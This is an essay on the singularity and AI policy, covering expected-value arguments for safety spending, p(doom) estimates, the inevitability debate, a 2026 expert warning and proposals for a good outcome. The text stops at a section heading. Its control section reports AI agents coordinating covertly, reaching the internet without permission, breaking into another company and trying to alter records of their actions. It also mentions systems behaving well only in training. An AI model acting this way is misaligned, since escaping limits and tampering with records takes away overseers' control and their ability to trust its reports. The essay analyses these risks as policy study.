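Economists compare uncertain benefits by multiplying the size of each benefit by its probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a singularity, and that a bad one would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Suppose also that a programme of research and regulation would raise the chance of surviving a singularity by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 80% to 80.1%. The programme is then worth

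0.05 × 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000 expected lives.

The programme has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody, so the figure of 400,000 lives is a probability-weighted average, not a number it could actually save. If the programme cost $1 billion, that would be $2,500 for each expected life saved. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, so the programme would be a bargain by their standards.

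The table shows what happens as the chance of a singularity falls to a thousandth of its original value while everything else stays the same.

| Chance of a singularity | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Cost per life of a $1 billion programme | Expected lives saved, counting 10 million billion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400,000 | $2,500 | 500 billion |
| 0.5% | 40,000 | $25,000 | 50 billion |
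| 0.05% | 4,000 | $250,000 | 5 billion |
| 0.005% | 400 | $2.5 million | 500 million |

In the bottom row, the programme would still pass an American regulator's test, but it would no longer be exceptional. Many health programmes save lives for far less than $2.5 million each, so a donor who cared only about people alive today should support those first. If we count only people alive today, the argument is very strong if the chance is a few percent and ordinary if it is a thousand times smaller.

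The last column uses a number from Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom argued that human extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would prevent every later generation from living. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years, there would be about 10 million billion future lives. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Even a 0.005% chance would therefore make the programme enormously valuable.

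This version of the argument also assumes that preventing people from ever existing is a loss comparable to killing them, which many philosophers deny, and that humanity would otherwise have a very long future. If some other disaster were going to end humanity within a thousand years, a population of 8 billion with 80-year lives would produce only about 100 billion more people, a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's number. The version that counts only living people avoids both assumptions but requires a higher chance of a singularity.

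The least certain number in the calculation is the 0.1 percentage points, because nobody has measured how much any programme would improve the odds of survival, and a programme might worsen them. If it had a 60% chance of raising the odds by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of lowering them by as much, the average gain would be 0.02 points, and the 400,000 expected lives would fall to 80,000. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the programme would save no lives on average, however high the stakes, and if harm were more likely than benefit, high stakes would be a reason not to run it.

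Efforts to steer AI could backfire. Chan and colleagues point out that badly designed controls might let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. They also warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rival states towards a preemptive attack. Publicizing the possibility of an intelligence explosion could encourage governments to race for that lead.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

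If a big enough benefit can make up for any probability, however small, maximizing expected value seems to lead to absurd conclusions. Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises to return tomorrow with an astronomically large reward if his victim hands over his wallet today. The victim thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But as long as he gives the promise any chance of being true, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, and some philosophers propose ignoring probabilities below a certain threshold.

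A 5% chance of a singularity is far higher than the chance that the mugger keeps his promise, and homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than 5% in any given year. But the chance that the programme makes the difference is only 1 in 20,000. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly a healthy middle-aged man's chance of dying within a day, and such men do not worry about it. By his rule, the programme would be worthless even if the chance of a singularity were the original 5%.

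But Buffon's rule gives strange results. The chance of a fatal crash on any one car journey is far below 1 in 10,000, yet wearing a seat belt is sensible because it takes almost no effort. The result also depends on how people divide up the work. Someone following the rule would accept a programme with a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. But if 1,000 teams shared the work equally, each team's chance would be about 1 in 5 million, and the same person would reject every team's part. A single researcher or donor, like a single voter, nearly always has a tiny chance of making the difference, but this is a poor reason for everyone to do nothing.

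A better reason to distrust tiny probabilities is that people cannot estimate them. Evidence such as the returns to past research and METR's measurements at Anthropic bears on whether the chance of an intelligence explosion is nearer 1% or 20%, but no evidence could show whether a programme's chance of preventing extinction is one in a million or one in a billion. If someone multiplies such a guess by 10 million billion lives, the error in the guess determines the answer. The same method would also make many other unlikely dangers look overwhelmingly important, including some that call for opposite policies.

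So the objection works against a case for steering that relies on vast stakes to make up for a tiny probability. It is much weaker if the chance of a singularity is at least a few percent and we can understand how the proposed measures are supposed to work.

### How much would be worth spending?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) replaced the simple sum with an economic model. AI researchers informally use "p(doom)" to mean the probability of human extinction this century, usually because of AI. The model concerns AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If the AI's goals match human flourishing, it runs a fully automated economy that can grow by 20–30% a year, about as fast as computing power has. If they don't, people may die out immediately or later. An imaginary planner for all humankind decides how much to pay to reduce the risk, and whether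 to build the AI at all.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, even if it were low. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner would often choose not to build the technology. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They add that their model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk should be higher than the one they analyse.

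The acceptable risk of extinction depends on how much better life could become. Let a year of life today be worth 1 and extinction 0, and suppose that success would make each year worth *u*. If the risk of extinction is *p*, building the technology is a good gamble when (1 − *p*) × *u* is greater than 1, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/*u*. If success would make life 10% better, that limit is about 9%. If it would make life twice as good, the limit is 50%, and if a hundred times as good, 99%.

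Growiec and Prettner's planner is cautious because their main version puts a ceiling on how good life can get, however rich people become. Removing that ceiling was the only change they found that reversed the planner's decision not to build, because a large enough gain can then outweigh even extinction. This is the mugger's reasoning, used here to justify an enormous risk. But even without a ceiling, the planner would pay a remarkable amount to make extinction less likely. Someone can therefore be very enthusiastic about what AI might achieve and still want to spend heavily on safety.

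The model also depends on an estimate of the risk, and experts' guesses cover almost the whole possible range. Growiec and Prettner list 0% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and nearly 100% from Yudkowsky. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had given figures of about 10% to 25% while continuing to build the technology. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9% on average, with AI accounting for about 8 percentage points. That forecast may be too low, since forecasters can't be penalized for wrongly predicting survival if humans go extinct.

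Such wide disagreement is a good reason to distrust every number on the list, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Someone who is 90% confident in LeCun's figure and gives the other 10% to Hinton's should put the risk at 5%. They would have to be almost sure that LeCun is right to put it far lower.

The model can't show whether spending money would reduce the risk. A planner's willingness to pay is the value of a given reduction, assuming that somebody knows how to achieve it. If safety research achieved nothing, the right amount to spend on it would be zero, even with a 50% chance of extinction. The imaginary planner can also refuse the technology on everyone's behalf, which no real government or company can do.

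### Can anyone change the outcome?

In a passage of his 1993 essay that Noahpinion reprints, Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that research would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or artistic advantage. A country that banned the research would only ensure that someone else made the advances first. The people Chalmers met at West Point reasoned similarly.

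Competition is a powerful force, but Vinge's argument assumes that getting there first is an advantage. This holds for a better factory or weapon but not for a machine that its owner can't control, because the winner would suffer the same disaster as the losers. Rivals who all believed this would have a common interest in stopping. Actual rivals keep racing partly because they disagree about the risk, and partly because none can be sure the others would stop.

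More evidence might reduce the disagreement, and inspections might reduce the mistrust. Training a leading model takes huge data centres, which are much harder to hide than a few programmers. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways of checking compliance before they need an agreement. An agreement might still fail, but the problem Vinge described depends on conditions that people can try to change.

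A company can also pause on its own. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after about 1,200 of its AI agents had reached the internet without permission. One company's pause is little evidence of whether all its rivals would stop, or for how long, but it shows that competition does not determine every decision.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, denies that crossing the threshold is inevitable. An explosion becomes far more probable if companies choose to automate AI research, so its probability depends partly on their decisions. Chalmers likewise counted a deliberate decision to prevent a singularity among the things that could make his prediction fail. But the companies have already chosen to automate, and each gains a competitive edge by doing so sooner.

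Noah Smith made a different argument in November 2026. He is slightly more optimistic than Vinge and thinks people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but he does not believe they could stop it. If an explosion begins once AI reaches some level of ability, a slowdown only delays it. Halving the pace of progress doubles the time remaining, so an explosion due in 2028 would come in 2030, and one due in 2032 would come in about 2037. Smith thinks a few extra years would make little difference to a catastrophe. He also thinks that safety researchers would fall behind as soon as the explosion began, and that the superintelligent AI would then decide its own alignment.

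His arithmetic is right, but a few years could matter a lot. In 2023 the best AI systems could complete research tasks that take a person seconds, and by 2026 they could complete ones that take an expert hours or days. If three years can change AI that much, a similar delay could give safety researchers time to understand systems they would otherwise first encounter during a crisis. The delay would also postpone medical cures and other benefits, so it is worthwhile only if people use the time well.

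Smith's calculation also applies the slowdown only to the years before the explosion. Chan and colleagues propose, among other measures, a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, which would apply during the explosion itself. Suppose automated research could produce five years of progress, at today's pace, in six months. A rule that allowed only one year's worth of progress per year would spread that progress over five years. This would add far more time than halving the pace beforehand. It would also be harder to enforce, since companies would give up much larger gains, and it could work only while people still controlled the computers.

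The prospect of AI taking over alignment research makes early work more important. How a superintelligent system handled its own alignment, and that of its successors, would depend on the goals it already had. Chan and colleagues fear that misaligned systems might "poison" the development of later ones, but well-aligned systems might align their successors carefully. The goals of the first systems trusted to design their successors are therefore a good example of the initial conditions that Vinge thought people could set.

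Those goals would have to survive many handovers. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on its makers' goals intact, the goals would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations. With a 99% chance each time, that would rise to 82%. Small improvements in reliability before the process starts could therefore make a large difference later. It is unknown whether researchers can achieve such reliability, and Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight of AI systems by other AI systems an unsolved problem.

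Vinge and Smith make a serious case that people cannot prevent a singularity forever. If they are right, a policy of permanent prevention would fail. People might still be able to influence when a singularity happens, how fast it goes and what the first systems are like, and a policy of doing so needs only a modest effect to pass the test in the earlier calculation.

### Why not wait?

Even if effort can help, it might help more later. Researchers will know more about the technology as it develops, and much early work may turn out to be useless. Someone who took Good's forecast seriously in 1965 and spent a career writing safety rules for ultraintelligent machines would have known nothing about language models or the companies that make them. Better AI might also need only a week to solve problems that would take people years.

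In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine how far people can rely on that help. They disagree that everything depends on alignment, with aligned AI solving all our other problems and misaligned AI leaving us powerless. They expect AI to drive about a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make many decisions that would be hard to reverse. They call the developments behind these decisions "grand challenges", which include new weapons of mass destruction, the seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, the legal status of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

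MacAskill and Moorhouse give three kinds of reason for not leaving all of this to later AI. The first is that some challenges arrive before the AI that could help with them. An AI system might be good enough at biology to help design a weapon well before any system is wise enough to advise governments on how to respond. If the weapon caused a pandemic, a superintelligent adviser that arrived two years later would be too late to prevent it.

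Some opportunities also close early. Rival countries might agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while none of them knows who will develop it first. A country that was clearly ahead would have much less reason to sign. Better advice later could not restore the uncertainty that made the agreement attractive to everyone. The first people to claim resources in space might likewise be hard to dislodge.

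Finally, what people do beforehand affects when and how they use AI's help. Officials who have never used AI in their work might ignore good advice or trust bad advice. A legislature without access to the best models would be at a disadvantage against a president or company that had them. Chan and colleagues recommend introducing AI into policymaking safely and in advance, and giving citizens' groups timely access to systems that can help them detect and challenge unlawful government conduct.

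A problem can wait if it will arise late, if nobody will lose an important option in the meantime, and if people will be able to get trustworthy help with it from later AI. The engineering of asteroid mines can probably wait, but deciding who may own an asteroid might not, because a company or country could settle the matter by getting there first. Preventing the first powerful systems from being misaligned cannot wait, because the plan to rely on later AI assumes that people have already done this.

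Faster change would make waiting more dangerous. If a century of change took ten years, a crisis like the thirteen-day Cuban Missile Crisis might last about 31 hours, and a law that took five years to pass would arrive after fifty years' worth of change. Nothing would be lost if everything sped up equally, because people would get through more in each year. But Ord points out that automation may speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, careful discussion inside companies and society's ability to respond. If capabilities advanced ten times as fast as now and safety research five times as fast, each year would bring ten years of new abilities but only five years of safety work.

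The mismatch would vary from field to field. AI could help attackers find flaws in software and help defenders fix them, so Chan and colleagues think defence might keep pace with attack in computer security. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines, distribute them and give them to each recipient. The case for early action is therefore strongest where defence depends on factories, laws or human agreement.

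### The September 2026 warning

The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the most prominent case for immediate action, a paper by Chan and colleagues, on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Stan notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. Some of them work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, which gives them unusual knowledge of the subject but also means they are warning about something their own employers could slow down.

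Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the pioneers consider an explosion far from certain, and they do not claim that one is likely on any particular date. They write that automation has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger one, though newer systems are probably getting close. They still warn of an explosion because AI may soon do most AI research, the existing evidence is compatible with it, and the consequences could be extreme. They calculate that with full automation, even today's rate of efficiency improvement would make the AI research workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

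The authors see three main dangers. New threats could arrive faster than society can adapt to them. People could lose control of AI systems, because they would be less involved in building them and would gradually lose the skill to find mistakes. And one state, company or branch of government could become so much more capable than the others that they could no longer check its power.

As evidence about control, the paper cites a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had given the agents security tests to complete separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can escape badly secured test environments, but weaker evidence that they could keep operating for long after people noticed, because OpenAI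 found and contained the agents.

Because an intelligence explosion could move faster than ordinary policymaking, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare now and activate those preparations as evidence comes in. This largely answers the objection that it would be better to wait for more information, because a government can write a plan and build the tools it needs while leaving the most burdensome decisions until later.

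| Aim | Measures that the authors suggest considering | What they would cost or achieve if no explosion came |
|---|---|---|
| See what is happening inside AI companies | Standard reports on how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing; independent auditors based inside companies | Some administrative cost, but better information about AI in any case |
| Be able to slow or stop dangerous research | Safety conditions for continuing; a limit on how fast capabilities may grow; ways to shut down particular experiments; tools for checking international agreements | Little if nobody uses them, but delayed benefits if officials use them needlessly |
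| Prepare society for the effects | Emergency plans; medical defences against biological attack; limits on how governments use AI | Useful against several other dangers |

The measures in the first row are the easiest to justify, because companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either do not cover this internal use properly or do not specify what companies should measure. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* also stresses that the automation of AI research will take place almost entirely out of public view. The essay argues that policymakers should avoid hysteria and that automation deserves targeted policy action whatever its results. Reports and audits are targeted in this way, and even someone who thought an explosion very unlikely could support them, since they cost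 little and would help show whether that person was right.

Limiting the growth of capabilities is a much more serious step than requiring a report, and a government would need stronger evidence to justify it. A limit could delay treatments for disease, entrench a favoured company or give an advantage to a country that ignored it. Chan and colleagues recognize these drawbacks, but they don't estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk, so nobody can apply the earlier calculation to their proposals. Forethought's Eth and Davidson similarly propose both watching for early signs of an explosion and putting strong technical safeguards in place before AI takes over research.

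A plan that governments activate when evidence appears will work only if people recognize the evidence in time. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about how to describe a roughly twofold speedup, though they had access to much of the same data. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 12 weeks from start to publication. If AI were progressing ten times as fast as it is today, it would make more than two years' worth of progress at the present pace in that time. Governments would therefore have to agree beforehand on which measurements would trigger action and who would decide.

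## What outcome would be good for everyone, and how might it be reached?

A government that had agreed when to act would still have to decide what to aim for. Almost everyone wants to cure diseases and avoid extinction, but people disagree about how to share wealth and who should hold power. They also can't rely on an intelligence explosion to turn out well by itself, because a very intelligent machine might not care about people, and an obedient one might serve only its owners.

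### Intelligence without good values

A machine intelligent enough to cure cancer might not see that it is wrong to harm people, or might not act accordingly. Chalmers relates this issue to an old disagreement in philosophy. David Hume held that values are independent of rationality, so a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. Bostrom later named the Humean view of machines the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

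Simple programs fit Hume's view. A chess program searches for moves that raise its score, and if a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will use the same skill to lose. This is weaker evidence about a machine that can reflect on its goals, and Chalmers notes that not every mind has to keep its goals separate from its reasoning. But understanding morality is different from caring about it, just as a con artist can know what his victims would consider fair and still cheat them.

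The orthogonality thesis implies only that intelligent machines with bad goals are possible, not that they are likely. Developers do not choose goals at random, and a model that learns from human writing might pick up human values. The danger is still serious because a machine could harm people without hating them. Chalmers's example is a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about whether humans exist. It would have no reason to leave people land and energy that it could use for research, so he would not expect them to survive in the long run.

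### Obedient machines and concentrated power

Aligned machines could also produce a terrible outcome. Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that an entirely obedient superintelligence could do great damage if a dictator or a doomsday cult controlled it. Nielsen thinks the amount of power the technology confers matters most, whether a person or the machine itself is using it.

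Power could also become concentrated without anyone setting out to seize it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes several ways this might happen. Wages are spread more evenly than income from capital, so if machines replace workers, more income will go to the machines' owners. The first developer of superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody could close. Automated police and surveillance might let a regime stay in power without support from the public or even a wider elite.

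The bloggers Rudolf and Florence consider it lucky that industrialization tied national power to a large, educated and prosperous middle class. Governments that wanted strong armies and high tax revenues had a selfish reason to keep their people healthy and educated. If machines did the work and the fighting, that reason would disappear.

Misalignment and concentrated power need separate remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. A perfectly obedient AI would not rebel, but it would give its owner a more reliable tool for gaining power. Dictatorship would be less likely if everyone had a copy of the AI, but then groups that want to cause mass death would have one too.

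### Three accounts of a good outcome

Suppose a company builds an obedient superintelligence that triples everyone's income within ten years. The company also gains lasting control, so nobody can compete with it, regulate it or take the technology away. People are much richer, but they can no longer change how the world is run. The main proposals for defining a good outcome treat this case differently.

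*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI work out what people would want if they were better informed. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together". It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed.

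Agreement would depend on how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If the predictions were too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point, through which humanity could choose something better. He was unsure of the details, and wrote in the essay that it was already obsolete.

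Coherent extrapolated volition would probably rule out the company's lasting control, since many people would object strongly and a determined minority might be enough to block it. But this is a guess, because nobody knows how to do the calculation. The company would also have to build the procedure and accept the result, which would mean giving up control.

Bostrom's common good principle is much simpler. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on his 2014 book, developers should create superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity", guided by widely shared moral ideals. Bostrom wanted developers to adopt the principle early, as a moral norm that could later become law. The company in the example could claim to meet it because everyone is richer. Critics could reply that self-government is a widely shared ideal, but the principle does not specify who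 would settle the dispute. By then, the company could ignore its critics.

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people with very different politics, rather than trying to describe a perfect outcome. For example, someone may care little today whether a poor country spends 0.1% of its income on foreign aid, because the money would make little difference. But if a country became so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent life, even someone who cared only slightly about foreigners should want it to give that much. They derive criteria under four headings from many such arguments.

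| Heading | Main criteria | How the company with lasting control does |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fast progress, safe AI, the ability to prevent a global catastrophe, little chaos | Well; it might suppress a dangerous weapon more easily than rival states could |
| Allocation | A share for everyone, support for causes that cost little and that few oppose, no needless concentration of wealth or power | Well on income, very badly on power |
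| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer, sensible limits on creating new ones | Unknown, and outsiders could not enforce any standard |
| Process | Wisdom, technical understanding, quick decisions, rules that people can adapt | Quick and expert, but only the company can change the rules |

The criteria have no weights, so they do not give an overall judgment. They also conflict. Bostrom and colleagues think preventing a catastrophe might require a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order, which is close to what the company has become. Someone who feared cheap doomsday weapons above all might therefore accept the company's rule.

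I think the strongest reason to reject it is that the company's control would last. If each year there were a 1% chance of the company coming under leaders who would abuse the public, the chance of this happening within a century would be 63%. Nobody could remove the company the way voters can remove a bad government, and it could take back the extra income whenever it liked. A future that is good for everyone therefore needs both wealth and a way for people to correct mistakes.

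### Disagreement over values

Great wealth would make some disagreements easier to settle. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, 5% of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. Growing that much would take about two hundred years at the growth rates of the past century, but less than twenty at 25% a year. Many moral causes would also become cheap. A government that cared only slightly about animals might allow factory farming while meat was expensive, and ban it once everyone could easily afford the alternative.

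Wealth does much less to settle disputes about power, because two groups cannot both have the final say over the same law, however rich they are. Bostrom and colleagues reply that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. That is probably true, but those who end up running a dominant AI company or a powerful state may be exceptions.

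Yudkowsky answers the problem of disagreement with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda terrorists who are building a superintelligence. They are competent and worry about making a mistake that would ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American programmer in the same position. They could not persuade him to implement the Qur'an, but they might persuade him to distrust his present opinions and consult what all humanity would want if it were better informed. Yudkowsky thinks both sides should then follow that advice.

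This is a good argument for choosing a fair procedure instead of writing one group's doctrine into a machine, but it gives fanatics who are certain they are right no reason to compromise. The procedure is also not neutral, because programmers would have to decide what counts as a wish and how far into the future to extrapolate it. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable choices might lead to different final systems.

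Another objection is that the AI could overrule people for their own good. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping someone else should defer if told, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree". He would let the AI go further if it predicted that people would bitterly regret their choice. The person being overruled would find it hard to tell an accurate prediction from an excuse. One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a trusted person who would look at the predicted future and approve or veto it. But even an abolitionist from 1800 would have found parts of the year 2000 shocking, so a veto might also block moral progress.

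An AI could instead grant each person's wishes separately, which would avoid a tyranny of the majority. Yudkowsky objects that this choice could not be undone. A collective system could later hand decisions to individuals, but a system built around individuals could not revise the rules for how they affect one another. Someone would also have to decide in advance who counted as an individual, and what it would mean to grant the wishes of a six-month-old baby.

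### Who gets to decide?

Digital minds could make it much harder for people to choose an outcome by voting. Bostrom and colleagues consider what would happen if some of these minds could vote and copy themselves. If a single digital citizen and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber 100 million human voters within 27 days. Society would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let anyone who could afford more copies buy more votes.

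Excluding machines and animals would avoid this problem, but it might ignore beings that can suffer. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a forum post about drafting a founding document for superintelligence, recommends not basing the document purely on human interests. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let their extrapolated wishes determine whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. This gives humans the first decision about everyone else, which is hard to avoid because only humans can make it now.

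Asking for people's consent might not be enough either. Bostrom and colleagues describe a possible "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. If the company in the example had one, it could hold a referendum on its own rule and win. They suggest that consent might count only if each person had a capable AI adviser. These advisers would have to be independent of the company, so people would need to arrange for them before the company gained control.

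### Four ways of steering

People have proposed four main ways to make a good outcome more likely, and each affects misalignment and concentrated power differently.

| Approach | Effect on misaligned systems | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Shape the values of AI systems | Tackles the problem directly | May make it worse if systems learn to obey only their owners |
| Develop protective technology first | Limits some of the damage | Helps if many people control the defences |
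| Slow or pace progress | Gives researchers more time | Lets rivals catch up, unless the rules protect the leader |
| Share the gains | Weakens the incentive to cut corners in a race | Spreads wealth, but not necessarily control |

**Shaping values.** Chalmers calls the limits that designers build into a system "internal constraints." One option is a system that answers questions but has no goals of its own. He thinks this might be a useful first step, but that someone would eventually build more independent systems. Designers would then have to choose good goals, which is difficult because even goals that sound good could cause harm. A machine that wanted to satisfy human desires might change them to make them easier to satisfy, and one that valued the same things as people might compete with them for those things.

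Designers can inspect and change a system's goal if they write it as an explicit formula, but if the system learns instead, they can only reward good behaviour and hope that it comes from good values. Today's leading systems learn, so developers face the harder problem. The main weakness of rewarding good behaviour is that a system may behave well in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently when the situation changes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went far beyond their assigned task. Developers can also train a model to follow a written list of principles, but agreeing on the principles does not guarantee that the model will adopt them. Developers also cannot yet rely on other AI systems to supervise the model, as Chan and colleagues warned.

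**Protective technology first.** An invention's danger depends partly on what people have already invented. Nielsen's example is nuclear missiles, which would be less threatening if countries had developed an effective missile shield before many of them had missiles. Governments and donors can therefore reduce a danger by changing the order of discoveries, without permanently stopping any of them. They might pay for better vaccines and more secure software before AI makes it much easier to design viruses and find security flaws.

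The main weakness is that some dangers may have no good defence. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. If one of these recipes produced a self-replicating machine that nobody could contain, the only protection would be never to discover the recipe. It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Brain implants might help people keep up with a rogue AI, but they could also create new opportunities for misuse. The approach looks most promising in biology. Chan and colleagues expect defence to have more trouble keeping up there than in computer security, so a head start would be worth more.

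Chalmers proposed a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers give the first advanced systems a strong aversion to creating successors. People would study each generation before letting it help create the next. AI companies now do nearly the opposite by training their systems to be good at AI research. The speed limit that Chan and colleagues suggest would have a similar effect to Chalmers's proposal, but through law rather than the machines' goals.

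A limit that only careful developers obey could let careless ones take the lead. Competition also gives every developer a reason to spend less on safety, although *Superintelligence 28* notes that even a selfish developer would want some safety, because winning would be worth nothing if it ruined the world. An agreement between the leading developers would reduce this pressure and also slow progress.

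Delay also has a downside. Rudolf and Florence say that more than 50 million people die against their will every year, and Bostrom and colleagues count speed as a benefit partly because people alive now may not live to see the new medicine. Suppose superintelligence would quickly prevent nearly all of these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then lead to about 50 million more deaths. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would have to cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. If medicine improved more slowly, the delay would lead to fewer deaths, and a smaller cut in the risk would justify it.

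**Sharing the gains.** Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness requires everyone to benefit if AI goes well, because everyone bears the risk. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would die in an AI catastrophe along with the people who caused it. In his book, Bostrom suggested a "windfall clause", under which a company would keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share the rest equally among all people. With that ceiling, if a company made $10 trillion in a year, each of 8 billion people would receive about $1,100.

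Such a promise costs little today because few companies expect to earn that much, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if it won. A reader discussing *Superintelligence 28* objected that everyone will support the common good until someone gains an advantage and stops sharing. Investors may also prefer companies that have made no such promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in 2025 for reaching agreements while nobody knows who will lead, but a handful of companies are already well ahead of the rest. Binding contracts and laws would help as long as courts could still enforce them. If the winner gained lasting control, it could stop the payments at any time.

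### Wood's Singularity Principles

The futurist David Wood has tried to turn the prospect of a singularity into policy. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* lists 21 principles meant to guide the development of AI and other powerful technologies.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Analysing goals and outcomes | Question whether the goal is desirable; involve multiple perspectives; prepare for rare but extreme results |
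| Features of the technology | Reject opacity; make systems resilient and easy to verify and audit |
| Responsible development | Insist on accountability; penalize disinformation; maintain human oversight |
| Evolution and enforcement | Build consensus; provide incentives; halt development if people do not uphold the principles; pass laws |

Transpolitica's *Fast-changing technologies* argues that a technology tends to do more damage if it is widely used, powerful and not fully understood. Success makes all of this more likely, because a technology's backers want to expand quickly and have a motive to play down problems. Some optimists would accelerate development and deal with side effects as they appear. Wood, who sums up part of his view as "could does not imply should", replies that technologies with greater benefits also have greater potential for disaster. He does not think this alone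 is a reason to slow down, but he wants efforts to foresee and manage the risks to grow along with the technology.

Wood starts from catastrophic harm and very large benefits instead of fairness, because people disagree about what is fair. This probably makes his principles acceptable to more people, but less useful against the company with lasting control. His principles of involving multiple perspectives and insisting on accountability would count against the company, but none of the 21 headings directly limits how much power a developer may gain. Human oversight would not be enough, since the people doing the overseeing could all work for the company.

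The principles need more precise standards before anyone could enforce them. Researchers still understand little of what happens inside large language models, so a strict reading of "reject opacity", combined with the rule about halting development, would stop work on every leading AI system. Under a loose reading, a company could publish a partial explanation of its model and continue developing it. A regulator would have to specify how well developers must understand a system before making it more powerful, and would need the authority to stop developers who don't meet that standard.

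## What has the idea led people to do, and has it helped?

Wood calls himself a "singularitarian" on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he defines the word as someone who holds certain views about the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence. In a stricter sense, it means someone who works to bring about a singularity. Singularitarians in this stricter sense founded a research institute in 2000, and their circle later helped AI companies find investors. By 2026 some of those companies were warning about self-improving AI and had begun to hold back their own work.

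### From believers to activists

Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believes in the concept of a singularity. He belonged to the Extropians, a group that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Yudkowsky (2000) redefined the term in *The Singularitarian Principles* as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He also graded commitment, giving 25% to someone who helped when an opportunity came along, 50% to someone who looked for opportunities, and 80% to someone who planned and created them.

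Yudkowsky also required a Singularitarian to want the singularity for everyone. This excluded anyone who hoped to be the first mind uploaded to a computer and leave everyone else behind, but someone who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity could still qualify, only if they accepted dying too. The rule kept out people who wanted power for themselves, but it did not require anyone to make the singularity safe.

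Kurzweil's 2005 book used "Singularitarian" more loosely, for anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, a definition that doesn't require them to act.

### The Singularity Institute changes course

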